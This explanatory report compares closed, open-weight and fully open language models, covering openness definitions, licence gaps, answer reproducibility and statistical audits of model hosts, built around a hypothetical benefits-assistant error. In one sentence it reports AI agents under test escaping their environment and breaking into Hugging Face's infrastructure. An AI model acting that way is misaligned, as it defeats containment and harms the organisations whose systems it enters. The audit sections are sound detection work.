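# Inspecting, modifying and correcting open-weight and closed AI models, and who is accountable for their wrong answers

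## What users receive with closed and open models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies and public bodies build them into search engines, help lines and office software, and people act on the answers when they fill in a tax form, choose a medicine or apply for a benefit. Some of the answers are wrong, and what anyone can do about them depends partly on how the model's developer (the organisation that trained it) released it.

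The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute its output. Everyone else uses the model through an app, such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though the developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training code and all or most of its training data.

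### How a model produces an answer

The code that runs a language model splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, and an algorithm sets them during training. It adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake on an example (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for preferred outputs. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. A user who types "that is wrong" may get a better reply in the same conversation,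 but the weights do not change.

A conventional benefits calculator would store an income limit in one line of code or one cell of a table. If the figure is wrong, a programmer can find and correct it and be fairly sure that nothing else has changed. A language model has no single line or cell that holds the limit. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from China, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The same weights are also used to produce answers on other subjects.

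Nor does a wrong answer require a mistake in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that errors would arise even if every training sentence were true. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half drawn at random from the plausible falsehoods, and sort them by the probability that the model assigns to each: above a certain threshold counts as true, below it as false. Then

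err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements that land in the wrong pile, |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not it, so |V| / |E| is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pre-training. That leaves the sorting term. Nothing else in the text helps to predict a birthday, so the sorting goes badly for any date the model has rarely or never met. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

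That figure applies to a model straight after pre-training. Post-training could in principle teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model for high scores also trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A city's income limit for a particular benefit seems to be a similar kind of fact, because few documents state it, it is hard to infer from other facts, and it changes.

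### The parts of a deployed system

Errors can start in a model's weights or in other parts of the system. End users interact with a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, rather than directly with a model such as GPT-5. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore defines a closed model by what an outsider sees, which is text going into a hidden procedure and text coming out. That procedure may include several models and other processing steps.

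Eight parts of an AI system matter when someone wants to trace an answer. The weights and the running code compute the answer. The training code and the training data produced the weights. The system runs without that code and data, so a developer can leave them out and still release a working model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the service's operator places before the user's question. Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the input so the model can answer from them. Filters block or alter inputs or outputs. A licence, or a service's terms of use, sets out what people may do with these parts.

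| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes, sometimes with copies saved during training |
| Running code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually no | All or most |
| System prompt | API customers write their own; the developer may add a hidden one | Not in the release; whoever runs the service writes it | Not in the release; whoever runs the service writes it |
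| Retrieved documents | Come from the customer or from the developer's search tool | Not in the release; whoever builds the service picks them | Not in the release; whoever builds the service picks them |
| Filters | The developer's, mostly undisclosed | Whoever runs the model chooses them | Whoever runs the model chooses them |
| Licence | Terms of service | Anything from very permissive to quite restrictive | Often no limits on use, with exceptions |

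The middle column describes the most common kind of release. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces it to February 2023, when Meta released its Llama model as weights plus the code to run them. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, listed 17 components of a complete release and found that most releases included only the model's architecture and final weights. The usual example for the right-hand column is the research institute Ai2 (2025), which published the whole 5.9-trillion-token dataset behind its Olmo 3 models. According to the release post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, it also released the code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Such releases account for a minority of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads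 in 2022 to 39% in 2025. People disagree about how much of this a developer must release before it may call a model "open source".

The system prompt, retrieved documents and filters are part of the service that runs a model, and no kind of model release includes them. Someone who downloads every file of Olmo 3 still cannot tell what prompt, documents or filters a particular website uses with it.

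### Inspecting, modifying and correcting

Advocates of open models often cite the freedom to study and change them. When a model gives a wrong answer, three separate abilities matter. Inspecting means finding out why the model gave that answer, modifying means changing how it behaves, and correcting means stopping a particular error without causing others.

Inspection depends most on what the developer releases. A customer of a closed model usually has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs, and they can learn something by rewording a question and seeing how the answer changes. Weights allow white-box access, the ability to read and alter the model's internals. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights give some insight into an output, but that a full inspection also needs the training code and either the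 data or a detailed account of it. The Initiative campaigns for open source, but its point is sound as far as it goes, because weights are the result of training and don't record what the model learned from each document.

Modifying a model takes less access than inspecting it. Anyone who can write a system prompt can change a model's behaviour, and some developers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, for closed models without showing customers the weights. Customers can therefore modify a model without understanding how it works.

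Correcting is the most demanding of the three, because fixing one answer must not make others wrong. If an engineer fine-tunes a model until it gives the right income limit for a rent subsidy, the model may start giving the same figure for a heating allowance, or applying a single person's limit to couples. Only tests on those related questions would reveal the new errors. If the original error came from an outdated document supplied to the model, however, a clerk can correct the answer by replacing the document, without access to the weights.

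One advantage of closed models is that their hosts can roll out a fix to every user at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make anybody install an update, so copies that aren't updated keep their faults.

### Permission, access and capacity

A person can have permission to use a model and a copy of its weights but no computer able to run it, as Kimi K3 shows. Its licence lets people download and use the model, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (Willison, 2026). The weights are on a public website, but they take up 1.56 terabytes, and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about a fiftieth of them.

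A good laptop can run the smaller Olmo 3, because its 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Organisations that want the stronger models have to buy or rent graphics processors, and *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) calls the limited memory of those processors a key barrier to self-hosting. A service for a whole organisation must also answer many people at once without long waits.

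Using open models in practice also takes staff time. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey, run with Mozilla in May 2026, of 1,494 software developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of the open-model users ran them in live products, compared with 63% of closed-model users. The difficulties they named most often were deployment, scaling, upkeep and infrastructure, while model quality ranked near the bottom. The share of closed-model users running them in live products rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models stayed between 53% and 57%.

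Most people use open-weight models through a host, an organisation that runs the model on its own computers for others. Kalai and colleagues asked their birthday question in DeepSeek's app, although DeepSeek-V3's weights are public. Seven providers were selling access to Kimi K3 through a single marketplace on the day it came out. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers in late-2025 data from AI Ping, their own company's service. Twenty-four of these providers offered at least one DeepSeek model.

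Hosts that offer a model under the same name may not be running the same model. A host may compress the weights to save memory, fine-tune them, add safety layers, rewrite prompts or send requests to a related variant. Li and colleagues list these as possibilities but did not test how often they happen. They did find large differences between hosts of the same model in speed, handling of technical errors and maximum input length. A shorter input limit can directly affect an answer if a long document no longer fits and the relevant paragraph is cut off.

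An open-weight model accessed through a hosting service is about as opaque to its users as a closed one, but other people with the necessary hardware and skill can download the published weights and inspect them.

### Developer, host, deployer and end user

Up to four parties are involved in an AI model's answer. The developer trains the model, the host runs it, the deployer builds it into a service or uses it in its own work, and the end user asks the question. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Moonshot both develops Kimi K3 and sells access to it, and a city with its own servers could be both host and deployer.

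Each party sees only part of the system. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own system prompt, and that deployers and users are often unaware of the prompts others have added. Researchers call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes from Cobbe and colleagues (2023) and explains as each party's poor view of anything beyond its direct contractual partners.

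*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why the people who bear a risk may never learn of it. A supplier may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created a risk. Sometimes the fault lies in how two suppliers' components interact and appears only once the service is in use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have in some settings pushed the management of risk onto end users, who have little practical control over it.

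### The benefits case

In a hypothetical case, a city's benefits website has an assistant built on a language model that a separate company hosts. A woman who earns €1,950 a month asks about the income limit for a rent subsidy. The assistant gives the limit as €1,800. The real limit is €2,100, so she qualifies, but she has no reason to doubt the city's website and does not apply.

That reply could have several causes, and the applicant would see the same text in each case. €1,800 may have been last year's limit, with the old page still among the documents the assistant searches. An official at the city could find that in minutes. The search may have returned nothing, and the model may have produced a plausible figure from its weights, which would show up only if someone had kept a record of the full input. The right page may have been too long for the host's input limit, in which case neither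 the city nor the developer would see anything wrong on its own side. Or the page may have listed different limits for different households, and the model picked the wrong one.

If the city chose a closed model, it can change its prompt and its documents, but it has to ask the developer for anything else. With an open-weight model, it could also download the weights or pay someone to examine them. With a fully open model, that person could also search the training data for the figure. It is less obvious whether any of this would have helped the applicant. The remaining questions are who could have found the error, who could have fixed it, and who must answer for it.

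## How to tell open weights from open source

Developers call very different releases "open". Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), reviewed sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The label is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do with a model. Five checks are more reliable, and most start from the model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models and datasets.

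### Five things to check

The first test is whether outsiders can download the weights. If they cannot, the model is closed, and customers cannot look inside it, move it to another host or keep an old version running after the developer withdraws it. Announcing a release is not enough, and Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not yet published. It also matters which weights are published. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including the weights straight after pre-training, copies saved during training, and compressed versions. If a developer publishes only the finished chat model, nobody else can tell whether an error was already present before post-training.

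Open-weight releases normally include the code that runs the model, but developers often leave out the code they used to prepare the data and train the model. Without that code, other people can still fine-tune the model using their own, but they cannot rebuild it and will struggle to work out which stage of training introduced a fault. If the evaluation code is also missing, they cannot rerun the tests behind the published scores exactly as the developer did.

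A developer may publish all of a model's training data, a detailed account of it, or next to nothing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in their records there, as of August 2025. Without the data, an investigator can see that a model gives €1,800 as the limit for a rent subsidy, but not whether it learned the figure from an outdated page. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that outsiders also cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly it represents different groups.

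The licence determines what people may do with the files they have. Without one, copyright law by default allows only the author to use, change or share the work.

Documentation is the last check. A model card should describe how the developer built and tested the model and what the model is for. If the card doesn't give the training data's end date, for example, a city official cannot tell whether the data could include this year's income limit.

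A release without weights is closed. A release with weights is open-weight if it lacks the training code or a proper account of the data, or if its licence restricts how people use it. A release that passes all five checks is open source, and if it also contains all or most of the data, it is fully open. People disagree about whether a release with everything except the data itself is open source, and this question drew more discussion than any other while the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition.

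### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative already maintained a definition of open source software. It brought together more than 100 participants from 27 countries to write one for AI, and its board approved version 1.0 in October 2024, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*.

The Open Source Initiative defines an AI system as open source if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

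These freedoms are of little use if the developer withholds what people need to exercise them. The older software definition therefore requires the "preferred form" for making modifications, the form a programmer would choose to work on, which for a program is the source code. Publishing only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read, does not meet this requirement.

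For a machine-learning system, the preferred form has three elements. The first is the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings. The second is the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. The third is "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and state where to get it.

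The definition does not require developers to release the data. It applies to parts of a system as well as whole systems, so a developer who advertises "open source weights" must also release the code and the data information. It sets no standard for safety or accuracy, so an open source model may be wrong as often as any other.

### Why source code is a poor analogy

Programmers read source code to understand a program and edit it to change the program. A compiler turns the same code into the finished product, so the same source gives the same result. In a language model, different parts serve these purposes.

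The weights determine a model's answers, but as with a compiled program, nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Engineers modify weights directly when they fine-tune a model, though programmers seldom edit compiled programs this way. The training data is readable and shaped the weights, but hardly anyone changes a large model by editing the data and retraining from scratch, because of the time and computing power it takes. The training code is also readable, but running it on different data would produce a different model.

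The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Developers can reliably rebuild the kernel from its source, while even a model's creators find it hard to repeat their own training run. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset or the model itself should count as the source, and leave the question open. They add that there seems to be no simple way to remove information from a trained model without retraining it. If Ai2 deleted a page with an outdated benefit figure from the published dataset of its Olmo model, existing copies of Olmo would still give the old figure.

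### The dispute over training data

The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks training data is the source code of a neural network, because developers use it to program the network. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier, 2024) therefore rejects a definition that allows the data to stay secret, and suggests calling such releases "open weights". Shortly before the definition came out, a developer at Debian (2024), a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, raised the same objection on its mailing list. The developer, who had drafted an unofficial policy on machine-learning models for Debian six years earlier, called the data the most pressing problem with the definition.

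The Initiative's main reply is that developers often have no right to share data they may lawfully train on. Copyright law may allow training on a text but not republishing it. Privacy law protects medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has protections of its own. A work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The Initiative argues that if every open source model had to come with all its training data, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models trained on open data, and hospitals could not have an open source model trained on patient records.

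It also reports that volunteers who analysed existing systems during the drafting concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the training data did. It argues that someone who wants a model without the unshareable data can take the published code, leave that data out and train a new one.

Schneier grants the point about medical data and objects mostly to the name. But the Initiative's explanations demand more than its definition does. The *Frequently Asked Questions* sort training data into four classes: open data, which anyone may copy and reshare; public data, which anyone can inspect while it stays online; data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee; and data that the developer cannot share. They state that the developer must share open data. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, similarly told Schneier's readers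 that a developer must release all the data it legally can. The definition requires only a description and lists. A company that could lawfully publish a dataset it owns, but preferred not to, could probably comply by describing it well.

The Initiative has the stronger argument about modification, since engineers fine-tune models every day without the original data. But the critics are right about study. A description of the data might record that it includes public-sector websites collected in a certain year without showing whether the page with the €1,800 limit was among them. A list of web addresses would be more useful, but the Initiative itself acknowledges that links break, and if a city overwrites the page every January, an investigator won't find the old version there. A "substantially equivalent" system doesn't help much either, because a rebuilt model could be just as good overall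 and give a different wrong figure. Someone could look the number up only in the stored data, and they would still need some assurance that the developer used that data.

The Open Source Initiative holds that open weights give people only some of the four freedoms, and those only to a certain degree. It published its current position on 16 September 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies had signed an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. The Initiative agreed with them that open weights widen access and competition, and let people choose where to run a model and fine-tune it on their own data. On a page about open weights, it accepts that they may be enough for some low-stakes applications but considers them insufficient in fields such as healthcare and lending. Landay more bluntly describes open weights as "open distribution".

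The definition may still change. In October 2026 the Initiative held the first of a series of meetings about its future, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

### Degrees of openness

Other researchers prefer to describe a release in detail rather than pass or fail it. In 2026, François and her co-authors set out a framework for doing this in *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They deliberately give no list of requirements. The work began in February 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and campaigners. Basdevant and colleagues published a first version that year.

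In that version, the model sits in the middle of a stack and consists of datasets, code and weights. Above it is the product, with its interface, system prompts and usage records. Below it are the chips, storage and software libraries it runs on. Documentation, safeguards and licences can attach to any of these parts, and a developer can release each part more or less openly. Co-author Mark Surman explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that a system may have open weights and closed training data, or open code and hardly any documentation of how its developer evaluated it. The framework also covers the deployed service, which the checks on a model release leave out. In the benefits case, the outdated document would be in the deployed service.

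Which parts of a model someone needs depends on the job. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, reports that Hugging Face failed to contain the intrusion using closed models from American companies and turned to a Chinese open-weight model for help. Its staff needed a model that would do the work, and they didn't need its training data. An auditor trying to find out where a model got a false income limit would need that data.

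A yes-or-no definition hides such differences. Volunteers who tried out the Initiative's definition in 2024 found that neither Meta's Llama 2 nor StarCoder2, a model for writing code, met it, though StarCoder2 came far closer and would probably pass if its developers changed the licence. But a single threshold gives buyers and legislators a standard to refer to, which matters where a law exempts open source models from some of its duties. It also makes the word "open" harder to misuse. Landay complains that a company can withhold its data and training code and still call the result open, and a purely descriptive framework does not prevent this.

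The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues, lies between the two. It has three ranked classes, each with its own list of required components. Stanford's institute has adopted the top class, "Open Science", as its standard. Ranks and scores such as 7 out of 10 share a weakness, which is that they put unlike things on one scale. Good documentation cannot make up for missing data when someone needs to search the data. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes replacing the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

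The two approaches can work together. Maffulli and his co-authors offered the 2024 framework partly as a basis for definitions. A list of parts is more useful to someone facing a wrong answer, because they can compare it with the parts they need. A city writing a tender probably needs the threshold as well, or bidders will use their own meaning of "open".

### What licences allow

Most licences on open models come from software or publishing. Permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost anything as long as people who pass the work on keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Copyleft and share-alike licences also require modified versions to carry the same terms. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows both kinds.

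Open source does not allow limits on who may use a model or for what. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of restrictive licences. Upstage released its SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct model under a licence that prohibits commercial use. Some licences written for AI forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. "No derivatives" licences allow people to share a work only if they leave it unchanged, so an engineer who corrected an error in a model under such a licence could not publish the corrected version.

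It is unclear how far a developer could enforce these limits. The Initiative refers to "terms" for weights rather than licences because courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. Some legal scholars also doubt that many AI terms of use are enforceable. A public body would be unwise to rely on those doubts, since whoever the developer sued would bear the legal costs of testing them.

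### Missing and wrong licences

Many people rely on the label on a model's page and never read the licence. In a February 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues tested whether the files behind these labels supported them. They started with models on Hugging Face that at least one user had "liked", traced them back to the datasets their developers named, and searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, for programs that load them. They found 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, all three had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The researchers then scanned the files in those chains for the licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

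| | Number checked | Licence text present | Copyright notice present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Only seven of the 462 datasets and models from fifteen prominent publishers had both the licence text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of the sites is responsible, because GitHub's users conventionally add a licence file to a project, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as an entry in the description. Among models that did have both, only 121 of the 2,104 links to applications preserved the notice.

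These figures measure missing paperwork, and a label without a licence file may still be correct. The researchers, who are not lawyers, warn that reuse could fall outside the licence if nobody can meet its conditions. A developer that has labelled its own model Apache 2.0 seems unlikely to sue people for using it under that licence. The sample is also narrow, because it includes only chains where the developer had named the training data.

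The risk is greater when the label covers material that belongs to someone else. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up from July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences at each step of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one step had no declared licence. Among the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every step, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive terms were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, and share-alike terms in 4.7%. The licence for StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, restricts how it can be used, but of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence, 314 no longer carried those terms.

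Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", a term that assumes a dataset's licence conditions should carry over to a model trained on it. Courts have not settled whether they do, so a changed label does not prove a breach, but it is a reason to look further. Some labels are clearly wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label although the rights holders had never given permission. Anyone relying on a licence should therefore read the licence file and the terms of any datasets the developer names.

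### Four releases classified

Anthropic's Claude fails the first check because outsiders cannot download its weights. The Initiative lists it, along with ChatGPT, as fully closed. Anthropic's terms of service determine what customers may do with the model, and customers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it trained and tested the model.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passes the first check because anyone can download its weights. But it is not open source, whatever Moonshot might publish about the data, because its licence requires larger sellers of model access to get a separate agreement. That conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. The clause would not affect a city running K3 for its own residents, but it could affect a large company hosting K3 for the city.

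Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, is in the same class. Stanford HAI names it and K3 as the most powerful open-weight models as of August 2026. Landay's criticism applies to both, because users can run the models but cannot see how the developers built them or what data went into them.

Olmo 3 is the most open of these models, because Ai2 published the training code and data along with the weights. The Initiative describes Olmo as open source AI, and an earlier version passed the 2024 trial of the definition, as did Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. That trial was not a certification, and the Initiative does not review individual systems, so users have to make these checks themselves. Checking the licence is worthwhile even for Olmo, because in the February study only 5.1% of Ai2's permissively labelled datasets and models included the licence text.

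## Reproducing a wrong answer and measuring how often it occurs

Suppose the woman in the benefits case kept a screenshot of the answer that gave her the wrong limit. A city official types in the same question, and the assistant replies €2,100, which is correct. The screenshot may still be genuine, because the assistant's answers may vary, or someone may have changed the model, the prompt or the documents since she asked. To find out, the official has to recreate the conditions of the first answer as closely as possible, then ask the question enough times to see how often the wrong limit appears.

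### What to record

To reproduce a wrong answer, an investigator needs the exact question and any earlier messages in the conversation. They also need the model version, the system prompt, any text the service retrieved, the sampling settings (which control how the code picks each token), the host with its hardware and software, and the date and time. How many of these six details they can get depends on how they access the model.

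| To record | Closed model, through its API | Open-weight model, through a host | Open-weight model, on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A name, sometimes with a date | A name, sometimes with the precision of the weights | The files themselves |
| System prompt | The customer's own; the developer may add a hidden one | The customer's own; the host may add one | All of it |
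| Retrieved text | All of it if the customer runs the search, otherwise whatever the search tool shows | All of it if the customer runs the search, otherwise whatever the search tool shows | All of it |
| Sampling settings | Some | Most, if the host applies them | All, including the starting number for the random choices |
| Hardware and software | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Date and time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

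A fully open model would have the same entries as an open-weight one, since running a model again doesn't require its training data or code.

The applicant can record only her question, the answer and the time. The city can record everything it adds to the model's input, including the page its search returned, but only if it set up a log before she asked. If it kept no log and replaced the old page the next morning, even someone with full access to the weights can't recover the input the model received.

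Customers cannot always rely on the settings they choose, because some hosts accept a setting and then ignore it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed eleven providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that in March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave API customers only partial control over sampling.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the running code turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature:

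p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives 91% to the token that begins the right limit and 9% to the one that begins the wrong limit. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the wrong figure then comes up about 1% of the time. At T = 2 it comes up 24% of the time. At temperature 0 the code always takes the most probable token. That makes the answers more uniform without making them more accurate, because a model that gave the wrong figure the higher probability would then produce it every time.

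Even at temperature 0, hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the engineer Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in eight.

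The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the total. For instance, with three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. A server processes several people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. One person's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

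Differences this small can change a token only where two candidates are almost tied, but one changed token can alter everything that follows. A model that gave €1,800 and €2,100 nearly equal probabilities could switch between them at temperature 0 as traffic changed. He rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. People who run open weights themselves can decide whether to accept the slowdown, while API customers depend on the provider. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the result, so the record should include them too.

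### Updates and retired models

The developer of a closed model can change it without changing its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls this the versioning problem. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, releases the changes to users at different times and, at least in the past, has not always announced them. GPT-4o existed in three dated versions, and a request for "GPT-4o" without a date could reach a different version after each release. Some services also adapt to a user's past conversations, so an official and an applicant may get different answers on the same day.

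These changes can be large. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. A complaint that takes a year to reach an investigator may likewise concern a model that nobody outside the developer can still run.

Downloaded weights don't change, and anyone can use a hash function such as SHA-256 to check that they have the right ones. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. If an auditor publishes the hashes of the weight files, other people can confirm that they are testing the same model. An API name doesn't provide this assurance, because the provider decides which files it refers to. The developer may still update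 or remove an open-weight release, so *How Open Must Language Models be* advises researchers to record where and when they downloaded it and to keep a copy if they can.

A hash doesn't help people who use the model through a host, because they receive answers and never the files.

### Checking which model a host runs

Users of a hosted open-weight model can compare its answers with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers hold the same character or token. Averaging these counts gives a similarity S, and the test statistic is

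MMD² = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 · S(reference, host)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. If the host runs the same model in the same way, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. The tester then works out how large an MMD chance alone would produce, for example by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference copy. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically caught about three in four altered models. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a hidden statistical mark to the text.

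In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each running one of four Llama models. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's failed every test, and Amazon's failed several. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The study discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose services all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

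A failed test doesn't show what the host changed or whether the answers got worse. On programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, distance from the published weights correlated only moderately with difference in accuracy. Some of the distances were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Later work looked at hosts that try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, but a system prompt telling a model it was Llama often produced the wrong name. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their text, but these did no better than guessing. Gao's test caught 8-bit compression of smaller models less than a fifth of the time, and it weakened on larger models when the host substituted only some of the answers. A host could also recognise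 well-known test questions and send just those to the real model. Token probabilities give stronger evidence than text, but several providers don't supply them. The remaining option Cai and colleagues discuss is secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but the host would have to agree to install it.

An honest host can fail a test as well, because it chooses its own temperature, system prompt and penalties for repeated words. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these choices from substitution. It runs the published model over each answer and calculates how surprising the text is:

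z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise at token t, which is larger when the model assigned the token a lower probability. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance that surprise would have if the model had written the text. A host's settings shift the scores of all its answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the scores back to around zero. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3. A host fails if it has more of these answers than the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

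TokenRhythm tried this on 26 honest services running two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents in API charges, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged a service at most 6.9% of the time. The company then simulated hosts that secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type, *API-TAIL* caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. TokenRhythm also tried versions of Gao's test and of a 2025 method, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. When set to tolerate the same range of honest settings, they caught none of the substitutions they faced.

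*API-TAIL* did worst when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, as served by its developer's own platform, and the requests resembled those of ordinary users. It never caught a 10% substitution, and it caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This result would worry the city most, because an older release is a likely source of last year's income limit.

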